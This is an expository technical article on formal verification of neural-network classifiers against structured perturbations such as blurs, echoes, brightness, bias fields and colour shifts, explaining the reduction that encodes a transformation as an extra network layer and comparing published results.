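# Formal verification of neural networks against structured, non-local input perturbations

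## What standard robustness proofs check, and why shifts and filters escape them

Formally verifying a neural network means trying to prove a statement about its output for every input in some set, whereas testing covers only the examples tried. Interest in such proofs grew with the discovery of adversarial examples, which are images that a network misclassifies after changes too small for people to notice. Researchers therefore usually check whether a prediction stays the same when each pixel of an image may independently become a little lighter or darker.

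Many ordinary disturbances are very different. A shaking camera blurs the whole frame, and a room adds an echo to a recording. These are structured perturbations, in which many elements of the input vary together according to a rule. Standard verification tools have no native way to express that rule because of the kind of region they search.

### Local robustness

A classifier takes a list of numbers, such as pixel values or audio samples, and returns a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Most networks in this literature consist largely of ReLU (rectified linear unit) layers. Each layer computes $\text{ReLU}(Ax+b)$, where $x$ is the layer's input, $A$ is a matrix of weights, $b$ is a constant vector, and $\text{ReLU}(v)=\max(v,0)$ replaces every negative entry with zero.

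A verification query consists of a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output. The property holds if the output meets the condition for every input in the set. Tools usually look for a counterexample, an input in the set whose output breaks the condition. The property is violated if the tool finds one and proved if the tool shows that none exists. If the tool reaches its time limit before doing either, the result is a timeout.

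Local robustness is the property that proofs most commonly check. It holds at a chosen input $x_0$ if the prediction stays the same for every input in a given region around $x_0$. That region is nearly always a box, in which each element varies independently between its own lower and upper bounds. For $x_0 = [1, 2, 3, 4]$ and a radius $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the first element can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, the second from 1.5 to 2.5, and so on. Proving local robustness at one input does not guarantee it at another.

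The boxes in use are small. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs, the customary radii are 2/255 and 8/255, or two and eight steps on a brightness scale of 255. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for current models trained for provable robustness. One model classifies 83.54% of test images correctly, and a verifier could prove robustness at radius 2/255 for 66.04%. At 8/255, which is already demanding, the corresponding figures for a model of the same architecture are 57.19% and 35.49%.

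### How a verifier reaches a proof

A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property. It is complete if, given unlimited time, it proves or disproves every property it is given. Incompleteness is the less serious flaw because it only leaves some properties undecided, while an unsound verifier's proofs can't be trusted.

A verifier is usually called sound if its bounds hold in exact arithmetic, but deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that a bound on the exact output need not bound the deployed network's output, because floating-point results depend on the precision and order of the operations. They built networks that detect and exploit these details of the deployment environment, and the networks misled every verifier they tried. Because they designed the networks to deceive verifiers,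 the result shows that such failures are possible, but not how often they occur in ordinary networks.

Current verifiers mainly use bound propagation, which starts from the bounds of the input box and computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on a network's outputs layer by layer. For a classifier, the verifier bounds the predicted class's score minus each other class's score. If the lower bound on every difference is positive, no input in the box can change the prediction.

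Linear bounds pass through matrix multiplications exactly, so the verifier loses precision at the ReLUs. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, call a neuron stable if the bounds on the value entering its ReLU do not cross zero. The ReLU then either passes every value through unchanged or always outputs zero, so it needs no approximation. A neuron whose bounds run from a negative $l$ to a positive $u$ is unstable, and the verifier has to enclose the ReLU's graph between straight lines. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the usual choice: an upper line from $(l, 0)$ to $(u, u)$ and a lower line through the origin with an adjustable slope between 0 and 1. If the incoming value $v$ lies between −1 and 3, for example, the upper line is $0.75(v+1)$,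 which allows an output of up to 0.75 at $v = 0$, where the true output is 0. These errors accumulate through the layers. A wider input box makes more neurons unstable and each error larger, so the method often fails on large boxes even when the network is robust.

When the bounds are too loose to decide a query, the verifier can divide the problem and bound each part separately, continuing until it has verified every part or found a counterexample. This method is called branch and bound, and *Closing the Loop* (2026) distinguishes two ways of dividing the problem. Input splitting cuts the input region into smaller pieces, typically by halving it along one dimension. Neuron splitting picks an unstable ReLU and handles its active and inactive cases separately. The ReLU is linear in each case, so its approximation error disappears.

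Both kinds of splitting can produce a huge number of subproblems. Fixing the state of every ReLU reduces the network to a single affine function, which is easy to check, but *Learning to Split* (2025) points out that $N$ ReLUs allow up to $2^N$ combinations of states. Halving every side of a box once produces $2^d$ pieces for $d$ inputs, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. Verification is NP-hard, and *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of subproblems can grow exponentially in the worst case. Which kind of splitting works better depends heavily on how many dimensions the region has.

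Outside the worst cases, combining bound propagation with branch-and-bound search works well on the queries people pose. The best tools at VNN-COMP 2026 all used this combination and ran bound propagation on GPUs. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Most of those queries used a box as the input region.

### Filters, shifts and the box around them

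A filter recomputes each element of a signal from its neighbourhood. It combines the values there using a small array of weights called a kernel, and applying the kernel at every position is called convolution. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (Duong, Le and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the signal [1, 2, 3, 4] and the kernel [1, 0, 0.5], a crude echo. Adding a zero at each end, to make [0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 0], gives the outermost samples a neighbour on each side. Each output is then the left neighbour plus half the right neighbour, since the sample itself has a weight of zero.

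| Position | Computation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0.5 × 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2 + 0.5 × 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 + 0.5 × 0 | 3 |

The result is [1, 2.5, 4, 3]. Neural-network software generally doesn't reverse the kernel first, as signal-processing textbooks do, which would give [2, 3.5, 5, 1.5]. The same operation applies to images with a two-dimensional kernel. If the kernel's weights are equal and sum to 1, it averages neighbouring pixels, which blurs the image.

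A shift is also a filter. The kernel [1, 0, 0] replaces each element with its left neighbour, which moves a signal one place to the right. If samples range from 0 to 1, the kernel turns the pulse [0, 0, 1, 0] into [0, 0, 0, 1], changing two of the four elements by the whole range. A box with one radius for all elements therefore needs $\varepsilon = 1$ to contain the shifted signal, whereas the demanding radius of 8/255 is about 0.03. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the box contains every possible signal, so a classifier could be robust over it only by giving every signal the same answer, which would make it useless.

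Separate bounds for each element help, but they still allow signals that the delay cannot produce. Even if the bounds fix the first two samples at 0 and let the last two range from 0 to 1, they include [0, 0, 0, 0], where the pulse has vanished, and [0, 0, 1, 1], where there are two pulses. If the delay can be fractional, with linear interpolation between samples, the signals that can occur are $[0, 0, 1-s, s]$ for $s$ between 0 and 1. These signals form a diagonal of the square that the bounds allow.

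The echo behaves similarly. As its strength rises from zero to full, the signal moves in a straight line from [1, 2, 3, 4] to [1, 2.5, 4, 3]. The tightest box around that line contains [1, 2, 4, 4], which no strength produces, because the third sample reaches 4 only at full strength, when the fourth has dropped to 3. The excess is modest with four samples, but with thousands, the box has thousands of dimensions while the echoes still form a line.

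Replacing the region with a tighter convex shape, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, does not always fix this. Das and colleagues observe that the set of images a geometric transformation can produce is typically non-convex. For example, the point halfway between the shifted pulses [0, 1, 0, 0] and [0, 0, 0, 1] is [0, 0.5, 0, 0.5], a pair of half-height pulses that no shift creates.

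A proof over the box still holds for all the shifted or filtered signals, because the box contains them. But the box may also contain inputs that fool the network and that the intended transformation cannot produce. These spurious counterexamples make proofs rare, and finding a counterexample no longer shows that the network fails under the transformation.

Duong and colleagues measured the effect on 3,564 queries about filtered speech commands, filtered heart recordings and blurred photographs. They let kernel weights range between a lower and an upper limit, computed the resulting bounds on every input element, and gave these boxes to a verifier. The verifier proved none of the queries, returning 3,546 counterexamples, which the team classes as spurious, and 18 timeouts. A search over only the strength of the filter proved that the prediction holds for 2,582 of the same queries. The team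 concedes that tighter boxes may exist, so this result probably overstates how poorly boxes perform. But Brückner and Lomuscio (2025) had already found the same pattern in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*. They verified robustness on standard benchmarks where the baseline method could provide no certificates.

Boxes are still usable for very small camera movements. MetaRoom, one of the VNN-COMP benchmarks, records the lowest and highest value each pixel takes as a camera slides or turns, and uses those values as the bounds of the box. The movements are on the order of 0.01 mm for slides and 0.00025° for turns.

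### Checking every member of a finite family

Some families of transformations can be verified without computing bounds. If there are only finitely many transformed inputs, one can run the network on each and check the output. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, built a system called VeriVis on this idea and applied it to twelve image transformations. For example, blurring kernels from 2 to 10 pixels wide come in nine sizes, and by their count there are 400 whole-pixel shifts of up to ten pixels in either direction.

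Rounding also reduces rotation to a finite number of cases, even though the angle can take any value. Each pixel moves along a circle around the centre of the image, and its rounded position changes only when it crosses a line midway between two rows or two columns. The rotated image stays the same until the next angle at which any pixel crosses such a line, so it is enough to check one angle in each interval between crossings. For a 224-by-224 image, at most 95,496 angles cover all rotations of up to two degrees in either direction.

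The approach needs no access to the network's internals, so Pei and colleagues could run it on commercial image-recognition services. It also worked on networks far too large for the proof tools of the day, such as Reluplex, which had handled about three hundred neurons. However, it can be slow. On VGG-19, a large image classifier, checking the nine blurs took 1.4 seconds per image and the 400 shifts took 8.6 seconds, but rotation took about 12 minutes and shearing 31.

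Pei and colleagues checked MobileNet, a smaller classifier, on 100,000 test images against four transformations: median smoothing, erosion, dilation and reflection. Each transformation had only three or four versions, yet MobileNet's prediction held under every version for 31.7% of images, averaged across the four transformations, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 70.7%. Some failures are understandable because the reflections include turning the image upside down, but median smoothing had the lowest rate, at 28.5%.

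Enumeration gives a complete answer only for the images it generates. Combining transformations multiplies the number of images, so nine blurs, 200 brightness levels and 400 shifts make 720,000. Enumerating rotations also depends on rounding to whole pixels. There is no comparably short list for a blur or an echo whose strength varies continuously and which is applied to floating-point values.

Testing a transformation only at a grid of strengths can miss failures between the grid points. Pei and colleagues plotted which brightness changes altered a prediction and found no obvious pattern along the range, so two safe strengths are poor evidence that those between them are safe. A continuous family of transformations therefore needs a proof that covers a whole interval of strengths at once. Verifiers can provide one if the transformation becomes part of the network, with its strength as the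 input.

### Structural robustness

Duong and colleagues introduced the term structural robustness to mean that a prediction stays the same when a perturbation changes input elements in a coordinated way. Other papers call these perturbations semantic. Duong and colleagues define two classes of them, both for an input $x$ with $d$ elements.

A linear position-invariant perturbation applies the same kernel $P$, at most as long as the input, at every position, giving $x' = P * x$, where $*$ is convolution. Blurs and echoes are examples. A linear position-varying perturbation multiplies the input by a $d \times d$ matrix $P$ whose rows each sum to 1, giving $x' = Px$. Each output element is a weighted sum of input elements, and the weights may differ between positions, as in a time warp that stretches one part of a recording and compresses another. Convolution can also be written as multiplication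 by a matrix, but the rows of that matrix need not sum to 1. For example, the weights of the echo kernel above sum to 1.5.

"Linear" here means that the output depends linearly on the signal when $P$ is fixed. The output can still follow a curve as the perturbation grows stronger, and for time warps it generally does.

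## Turning a transformation into a layer placed before the network

Once a blur or a change of lighting is part of the network, the verifier's input box only has to specify the range of strengths at which it is applied. This reduces the search space from thousands of dimensions to a few, and for many transformations it loses no precision.

### The general reduction

Let $N$ be a trained network, $x$ a fixed input, and $T$ a transformation that turns $x$ into $T(z, x)$. The perturbation parameters $z = (z_1, \dots, z_m)$ set how strongly or in which way the transformation acts, and $T(0, x) = x$. Let $Z$ be a box of parameter values that contains 0. The property to prove is that $N$ gives $T(z, x)$ the same class as $x$ for every $z$ in $Z$.

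Now define a second network:

$$M(z) = N(T(z, x))$$

The network $M$ takes $z$ as input. It computes the transformed input in a perturbation layer, which may consist of several layers, and then runs $N$ on the result. The claim is that $N$ is robust to the family of transformed inputs exactly when $M$'s prediction does not change over $Z$.

Suppose $M$ predicts the same class for every $z$ in $Z$. Since $M(0) = N(x)$, that is the class $N$ predicts for $x$. Every transformed input equals $T(z, x)$ for some $z$ in $Z$, and $N(T(z, x)) = M(z)$, so $N$ predicts that class for every transformed input. Conversely, suppose $N$ predicts the same class for every transformed input as it does for $x$. For every $z$ in $Z$, $T(z, x)$ is a transformed input, so $M$ predicts that class for $z$.

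The proof holds even if $T$ is nonlinear or maps two parameter settings to the same input. Checking whether $M$ keeps its prediction over a box is an ordinary local robustness query. If the verifier returns a counterexample $z^*$, anyone can compute $T(z^*, x)$, look at it or listen to it, and run it through $N$ to confirm the error.

$M$ works for only one input, because the numbers in $x$ have become weights of the perturbation layer. A different photograph needs a different $M$, although the part copied from $N$ stays the same. *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2023) applies the reduction during training, building a new $M$ for each image in a batch. These networks share every parameter outside the perturbation layer.

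Holding $x$ constant also keeps the layer simple. A contrast change multiplies each pixel by a factor $z$. If the pixel could vary too, the layer would have to multiply two unknowns, which a linear layer cannot do. With the pixel constant, the layer only has to multiply $z$ by a known number.

*Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2018) gives an early version of the encoding. It treats transformations as layers in front of an image classifier and translates the whole stack into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. One constraint fixes the image, while the transformation's parameters can vary within their ranges. Kouvaros and Lomuscio proved that the classifier is robust exactly when the program has no solution. Later papers moved the image into the weights, so that any verifier that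 accepts a network and a box of input ranges can handle the query. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) does this with a system called Semantify-NN, combined with existing bound-propagation tools. It requires only that the verifier can bound each activation function in the new layers between straight lines.

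### When one linear layer is enough

In the simplest case, the transformation has the form

$$T(z, x) = x + z_1 v_1 + \dots + z_m v_m,$$

where the vectors $v_1, \dots, v_m$ may depend on $x$ but not on $z$. What has to be linear here is the dependence on $z$, not the dependence on the signal.

Placing the vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $V$ gives $T(z, x) = Vz + x$. This is a linear layer with weights $V$ and constant vector $x$. If the first layer of $N$ multiplies by a matrix $A$ and adds $b$, then

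$$A(Vz + x) + b = (AV)z + (Ax + b),$$

so one can even fold the perturbation layer into it. $M$ then has exactly as many ReLUs as $N$. Since linear bounds lose precision only at the ReLUs, the encoding itself adds no error.

With one parameter, the transformed inputs form a line segment in input space. With two, they form a parallelogram, or a segment if $v_1$ and $v_2$ are parallel. A query with $m$ parameters therefore has only $m$ dimensions to search, however many pixels the image has.

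### The segment and its box

The echo that turns [1, 2, 3, 4] into [1, 2.5, 4, 3] shows what a verifier loses by using the box instead. Subtracting the first signal from the second gives the direction $v = [0, 0.5, 1, -1]$, so at strength $z$ between 0 and 1 the signal is

$$[1,\; 2 + 0.5z,\; 3 + z,\; 4 - z].$$

Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of the score $x_3 + x_4 - 6.5$. Along the segment, the score is always $(3 + z) + (4 - z) - 6.5 = 0.5$, because the rise in the third element cancels the fall in the fourth. The classifier is therefore robust at every strength.

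The tightest box around the segment lets the third and fourth elements range independently from 3 to 4. It therefore contains [1, 2, 3, 3], where the score is −0.5. A verifier that searches this box will correctly report a violation, but the counterexample is spurious because no strength of echo produces that signal. The third element equals 3 only at $z = 0$, and the fourth equals 3 only at $z = 1$.

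A more powerful verifier would not help, because the mistake was in the choice of region. The box contains the bad signals, which occupy an eighth of the square formed by the third and fourth elements. Cutting the box into smaller pieces only leads the search to a piece that contains them, so a complete verifier will always report "violated".

A proof over an enlarged region also holds for the transformation, but a violation leaves the result for the transformation unknown unless the counterexample is itself a transformed input. In the linear case, this is easy to check by testing whether $x + Vz = x'$ has a solution $z$ in $Z$, where $x'$ is the counterexample.

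Kouvaros and Lomuscio made this argument in 2018, warning that regions drawn around a transformation produce violations unrelated to it. In their example from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, an evenly brightened digit was at distance 17.16 from the original, while the same digit overlaid with random noise was at 16.02. Any region that includes every image up to the distance of the brightened digit must also include the noisy one, and it is much less clear that a classifier should read the noisy one correctly.

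A poor choice of parameters can reintroduce spurious counterexamples. Many blurring kernels have weights that sum to 1, which preserves the overall brightness. If each weight becomes its own parameter with its own range, the box $Z$ includes kernels whose weights don't sum to 1, and these darken or brighten the image as well as blurring it. Duong and colleagues point this out in *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* and use a single parameter to move all the weights together. Their proofs therefore cover only the kernels on that one path from no filter to full filter.

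### Bounds that remember the parameter

The reduction is exact, but a verifier can still lose its benefit if it discards the relations between neurons. The crudest form of bound propagation does this, because it keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. In the echo example, it keeps only the fact that the third and fourth outputs of the perturbation layer each lie between 3 and 4. These ranges describe the same box as before, so the lower bound on the score is again −0.5. Linear bounds retain the expressions $3 + z$ and $4 - z$, so $z$ cancels when the next layer adds them and the bound is exactly 0.5.

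Henriksen and Lomuscio proved a general statement of this kind for brightness. If the same number $z$ between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$ is added to every pixel, plain interval propagation through $M$ gives the same output bounds as propagation through $N$ with every pixel varying independently by up to $\lambda$. The new layer therefore doesn't tighten the bounds under that method, even though the set of brightened images is far smaller than the box of independently varied images.

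Splitting can recover the loss, provided it divides the parameter range. On a piece of width $w$, the interval bound for the echo's score is $0.5 - w$, so cutting the range of $z$ into three equal pieces gives a bound of about 0.17 on each, which is enough for a proof. Each piece has its own small box of signals, and none of these boxes contains [1, 2, 3, 3].

### Brightness and contrast

Adding $z_b$ to every pixel changes the brightness, so the corresponding vector is a column of ones. Multiplying every pixel by $1 + z_c$ changes the contrast, and its vector is the image itself. Together they give

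$$T(z, x) = x + z_c\,x + z_b\,\mathbf{1},$$

which needs one linear layer with two inputs.

Pixels usually have a limited range, however. With $z_c = 0.2$ and $z_b = 0.05$, pixels of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 become 0.29, 0.65 and 1.13. If 1 is full brightness, image software would normally cut the last value back to 1. Mohapatra and colleagues include this clipping in their layer using the identity

$$\min(\max(p, 0), 1) = \text{ReLU}(p) - \text{ReLU}(p - 1).$$

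For the third pixel, this gives 1.13 − 0.13 = 1. The encoding is still exact, but it is no longer linear, and it adds two ReLUs per pixel value, or 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image. Most of them may be stable, because only pixels that can cross 0 or 1 within the permitted range require approximation. Leaving out the clipping makes the query easier, but if the deployed system clips its images, the proof does not cover the cases where clipping would have occurred.

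Kouvaros and Lomuscio tested contrast and brightness changes on a small MNIST classifier with 1,481 nodes and 93% accuracy. In their narrowest setting, the solver reached a result for all 100 images in about 1.1 seconds each and found the network robust on two. In the widest, it reached a result for 97 and found the network robust on none. These failures are hard to interpret because the narrowest setting let one factor range from 0.01 to 0.03 and the other from 0.99 to 1.01, and Kouvaros and Lomuscio don't say which is which. If the second range is the contrast, the changes are tiny and the network is remarkably fragile, but if the first is, the digit almost disappears and the errors are unsurprising. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a solver can handle the encoding at this size than it is evidence about the classifier.

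The same paper encodes shifts by whole pixels. Each candidate shift gets a 0-1 variable, and a constraint makes exactly one of these variables equal 1. Shifts by a fraction of a pixel need interpolation, which required too many such variables, so Kouvaros and Lomuscio let every pixel vary by a further $\pm\rho$ to cover the interpolated images. A proof still holds if $\rho$ is big enough, but the region is larger, so a counterexample may depend on noise that no shift would create. Their proof of exactness leaves out this extra layer, so the "exactly when" applies to whole-pixel shifts without the added noise.

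### Smooth brightness fields in medical scans

Imperfections in an MRI scanner's magnetic equipment, and the way its fields interact with the body, make brightness vary gradually across a scan. A bias field models this by multiplying each pixel by a factor that varies smoothly across the image. *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* (Henriksen, Hammernik and colleagues, 2021) encodes such fields as network operations so that existing verifiers can handle them.

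The multiplier is a polynomial in the pixel's position. For an image with $H$ rows and $W$ columns, the third-order version at row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$B_{ij} = \sum_{t=0}^{3}\sum_{g=0}^{3} a_{t,g}\left(\frac{i}{H}\right)^{t}\left(\frac{j}{W}\right)^{g},$$

and the transformed pixel is $B_{ij}\,x_{ij}$. This looks thoroughly nonlinear, but the powers depend only on the position, which is known in advance. The only unknowns are the 16 coefficients $a_{t,g}$, and the result is linear in them. The column of weights for $a_{t,g}$ contains $x_{ij}(i/H)^t(j/W)^g$ for each pixel. Setting $a_{0,0} = 1$ and the rest to zero leaves the image unchanged, so $z_{0,0} = a_{0,0} - 1$ and the other 15 coefficients serve as the perturbation parameters.

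An additive field works the same way, except that its columns omit the factor $x_{ij}$. With only the constant terms, the multiplicative field reduces to a contrast change and the additive field to a brightness change.

In the ranges used in 2021, $a_{0,0}$ differs from 1 by at most $\varepsilon$, and each of the other coefficients differs from 0 by at most $\varepsilon/15$. Since the powers never exceed 1, the multiplier stays within $2\varepsilon$ of 1. The bias-field benchmark in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) sets $\varepsilon = 0.06$, so no pixel changes by more than 12% of its value.

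That benchmark directly demonstrates the reduction. Henriksen, Hammernik and colleagues had extended the verifier VeriNet for their experiments, and the team behind VeriNet supplied the benchmark's networks. Each CIFAR-10 image had a separate network with 16 inputs, 363,000 parameters and 45,000 nodes, and the property was an ordinary box around the coefficients. General-purpose verifiers such as MN-BaB, from ETH Zurich, ran on the benchmark alongside VeriNet.

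Henriksen, Hammernik and colleagues had already analysed much larger models. Their extended tool could handle models with up to 11 million trainable parameters and 6.5 million ReLUs, trained on CIFAR-10, the large photograph collection ImageNet, and fastMRI, a collection of scans from New York University. The features they added included input splitting on the coefficients.

Henriksen and Lomuscio's training experiments show how much it matters to track the parameters. They trained two versions of each network to resist bias fields, one using plain interval propagation for the bounds inside the network and the other using linear bounds in the coefficients. They then tried to prove both versions robust with the same method. The table gives results at the largest of their five perturbation sizes, with the robustness term weighted equally in both kinds of training. The MRI task was to assign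 each brain scan slice to one of four tumour classes.

| Network | Training | Accuracy | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, medium | Ordinary | 82.9% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, medium | Interval bounds | 46.3% | 35.2% |
| CIFAR-10, medium | Linear bounds | 76.6% | 62.9% |
| Brain MRI | Ordinary | 97.8% | 0.0% |
| Brain MRI | Interval bounds | 87.4% | 44.3% |
| Brain MRI | Linear bounds | 97.4% | 96.6% |

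At the smallest perturbation size, the two methods performed similarly, with interval bounds slightly ahead on the MRI network. The methods differed more as the fields grew stronger. The zeros for ordinary training could come from either fragile networks or loose bounds, because the method computes bounds without splitting. They therefore do not show that those networks fail on every image.

### Hue, saturation and lightness

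Colour changes need nonlinear layers. Mohapatra and colleagues describe each pixel by its hue (position on the colour wheel), saturation (distance from grey) and lightness, then vary one of the three. The classifier takes red, green and blue values as input, so the perturbation layer has to convert the result back to that form.

For hue they measure the position $h$ around the wheel from 0 to 6, with red at 0, green at 2 and blue at 4. As $h$ increases, the red component stays at its maximum until 1, falls to its minimum by 2, remains there until 4, and climbs back to the maximum by 5. Four ReLUs reproduce this path exactly:

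$$\phi_R(h) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(h-1) + \text{ReLU}(h-2) + \text{ReLU}(h-4) - \text{ReLU}(h-5).$$

At $h = 1.5$, halfway down the first slope, the formula gives 0.5. The red value is then $d\,\phi_R(h) + m$, where $d$ and $m$ are constants computed from the pixel's original saturation and lightness. Green and blue have similar formulas. Pixels with different starting hues reach the bends at different points, so shifting all the hues steadily moves the image along a path with many corners.

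Saturation is closer to the linear case. Each colour value moves in a straight line away from the pixel's grey level, and the only bends come from limiting saturation to between 0 and 1. Lightness has an additional bend at one half, because colours have less room to differ from grey as they approach black or white.

The lightness formula also shows how easily a perturbation layer can be wrong. The paper defines one component as $1 - |2l - 1|$, with the lightness $l$ limited to between 0 and 1, but the ReLU expression it gives as equivalent computes $|2l - 1|$. For a black pixel, the definition gives 0 and the ReLU expression gives 1. The error may be only in the printed formula, but a verifier would accept either layer, and a proof using the wrong one would apply to a different transformation.

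Mohapatra and colleagues compared their layers with two boxes around the pixels. One box used the same radius for every element, and the other let the radius differ between elements. They measured how large a colour change each method could prove safe, averaged over 200 test images. A grid search for failures supplied an upper limit. These are the figures for a fully connected CIFAR-10 network with six layers of 2,048 neurons, where one unit of hue is 60 degrees:

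| Change | Box, one radius | Box, separate radii | Colour layers | Colour layers with input splitting | Failure found by grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 0.00316 | 0.028 | 0.347 | 0.974 | 1.456 |
| Saturation | 0.00167 | 0.004 | 0.101 | 0.314 | 0.342 |
| Lightness | 0.00043 | 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.244 | 0.263 |

For hue, verification proved safety up to less than 2 degrees with the better box, about 21 with the colour layers, and about 58 with the layers and a divided range. For saturation and lightness, the remaining gap to the grid search is small, so a better verifier could improve these results only slightly. The absolute numbers somewhat overstate the network's robustness, since each test considered only a switch to one randomly chosen wrong class. This applies to all the methods, so the comparison between columns is still valid.

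A theorem in the same paper explains why splitting helps so much. If a verifier that uses linear relaxations proves a set of images safe in a single pass, with one set of straight-line bounds for the whole network, it has also proved every weighted average of those images safe. A line segment already contains all its weighted averages, so the linear case leaves nothing extra to prove. The averages of images along a bent path generally lie off the path. If one of them belongs to a different class, as when two rotated 3s blend into something like an 8, a single pass cannot succeed even on a perfect classifier. Dividing the parameter range gives each pass a shorter stretch of path, whose averages stay closer to images the transformation can produce.

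## Blurring, sharpening and audio filters

Filters are simpler to encode than colour changes. A filtered pixel is a sum of known pixel values, each multiplied by a kernel weight. If every weight changes linearly with the filter's strength, so does every filtered pixel, and one linear layer can describe the filter at all strengths.

### A kernel with a strength setting

Brückner and Lomuscio write the kernel as

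$$K(z) = Az + B,$$

where $z$ is the strength and $A$ and $B$ are constant arrays of the same shape as the kernel. Because convolution distributes over sums, a fixed image $x$ gives

$$K(z) * x = (A * x)\,z + B * x.$$

Both convolutions on the right involve only known numbers, so a machine-learning library can compute them once for each image. The perturbation layer uses $A * x$ as its weights and $B * x$ as its constants. On a colour image, the same kernel applies to each channel separately. A kernel with $m$ parameters needs $m + 1$ convolutions, but Brückner and Lomuscio use only one parameter in their experiments.

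The kernel must be the identity at $z = 0$ and the target filter at $z = 1$. The identity kernel has a 1 at its centre and zeros elsewhere, so it leaves the image unchanged. Each kernel entry is linear in $z$, so these two conditions determine $A$ and $B$.

Take a camera that moves diagonally during an exposure. The 3-by-3 motion-blur kernel at 45 degrees has weights of 1/3 along the diagonal from bottom left to top right, and zeros elsewhere. Each entry has the form $p(z) = az + b$:

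- The centre starts at 1 and ends at 1/3, so $b = 1$ and $a = -2/3$.
- The other two entries on the diagonal start at 0 and end at 1/3, so $b = 0$ and $a = 1/3$.
- The remaining six entries are 0 at both ends and stay there.

Together these give

$$K(z) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & \tfrac13 \\ 0 & -\tfrac23 & 0 \\ \tfrac13 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} z + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

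Suppose a pixel has the value 0.3, its upper-right neighbour 0.9 and its lower-left neighbour 0.6. Convolving with $A$ gives $(0.9 + 0.6)/3 - 0.2 = 0.3$, and convolving with $B$ gives the original 0.3. The layer therefore computes $0.3 + 0.3z$ for this pixel. At full strength, $z = 1$, the result is 0.6, the average of the three values.

The sum of the kernel's weights is also linear in $z$. It equals 1 at both ends, so it equals 1 at every strength, and the filter leaves the brightness of a uniform area unchanged except near the border, where the kernel extends past the edge of the image. If the software fills the missing pixels with zeros, a nine-pixel horizontal blur averages five real pixels and four zeros at the left edge, which reduces the brightness of a uniform image there to 56% of its original value. A real camera would have recorded light from beyond the frame instead of zeros.

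The same recipe gives the other two filters in the paper. A 3-by-3 box blur ends with nine weights of 1/9. The sharpening kernel ends with 2 at the centre and −1/4 for each of the four adjacent pixels, so at strength $z$ it computes

$$x_{\text{centre}} + z\,(x_{\text{centre}} - \text{average of the four neighbours}),$$

which exaggerates local differences. A blur only averages pixels and cannot push a value outside the normal range, but sharpening can. A white pixel of value 1 among black ones becomes 2 at full strength. A purely linear layer does not clip this back to 1.

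Brückner and Lomuscio leave out kernels with an even width because these have no central entry and so cannot represent the identity exactly. Spreading the identity's weight over the four middle entries would blur the image slightly even at $z = 0$.

### The same layer in VeriS

The tool that Duong and colleagues built for *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* is called VeriS, and has no connection with the similarly named VeriVis. For position-invariant perturbations it computes

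$$x' = z\,(P * x - x) + x,$$

where $P$ is the target kernel. This looks different from a parameterised kernel because it interpolates between two signals instead of two sets of weights. But if $I$ is the identity kernel, then $x = I * x$, and

$$z\,(P * x - x) + x = \big(z(P - I) + I\big) * x.$$

This is $K(z) * x$ with $A = P - I$ and $B = I$. Brückner and Lomuscio's conditions force these values, because $K(0) = I$ requires $B = I$ and $K(1) = P$ then requires $A = P - I$. For a given input and target kernel, the two methods therefore build a layer with the same weights. In the motion-blur example, VeriS would subtract the original 0.3 from the blurred 0.6 and get the same weight of 0.3.

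Each formulation has a small advantage. The VeriS formula needs only one convolution. It also returns $x$ at $z = 0$ for any $P$, so it can use kernels of even width as well, although these shift the image by half a pixel. The parameterised kernel allows several parameters and a starting point other than the identity.

Three groups have claimed to be first in this area. In *Towards a Certification of Deep Image Classifiers against Convolutional Attacks* (2022), Mziou-Sallami and Adjed presented what they believed was the first method for proving robustness to image filtering with an arbitrary kernel. In April 2025, Brückner and Lomuscio described their method as the first solution for specific filters such as camera shake. Duong and colleagues presented VeriS at the software engineering conference FSE in July 2026 as the first framework to define and verify structural robustness. Their September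 2025 preprint does not cite Brückner and Lomuscio.

For filters, the 2025 paper clearly predates VeriS, even counting from the preprint. Its own claim to be first needs qualifying, because Pei and colleagues had already verified averaging blurs by enumeration in 2017. Brückner and Lomuscio were the first of these groups to cover a continuous range of strengths for a chosen filter. VeriS mostly widens the range of applications, extending the filter encoding to speech and heart recordings and to low-pass, high-pass and echo filters. Its encoding of time warps is a separate contribution.

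### Blurred digits and photographs

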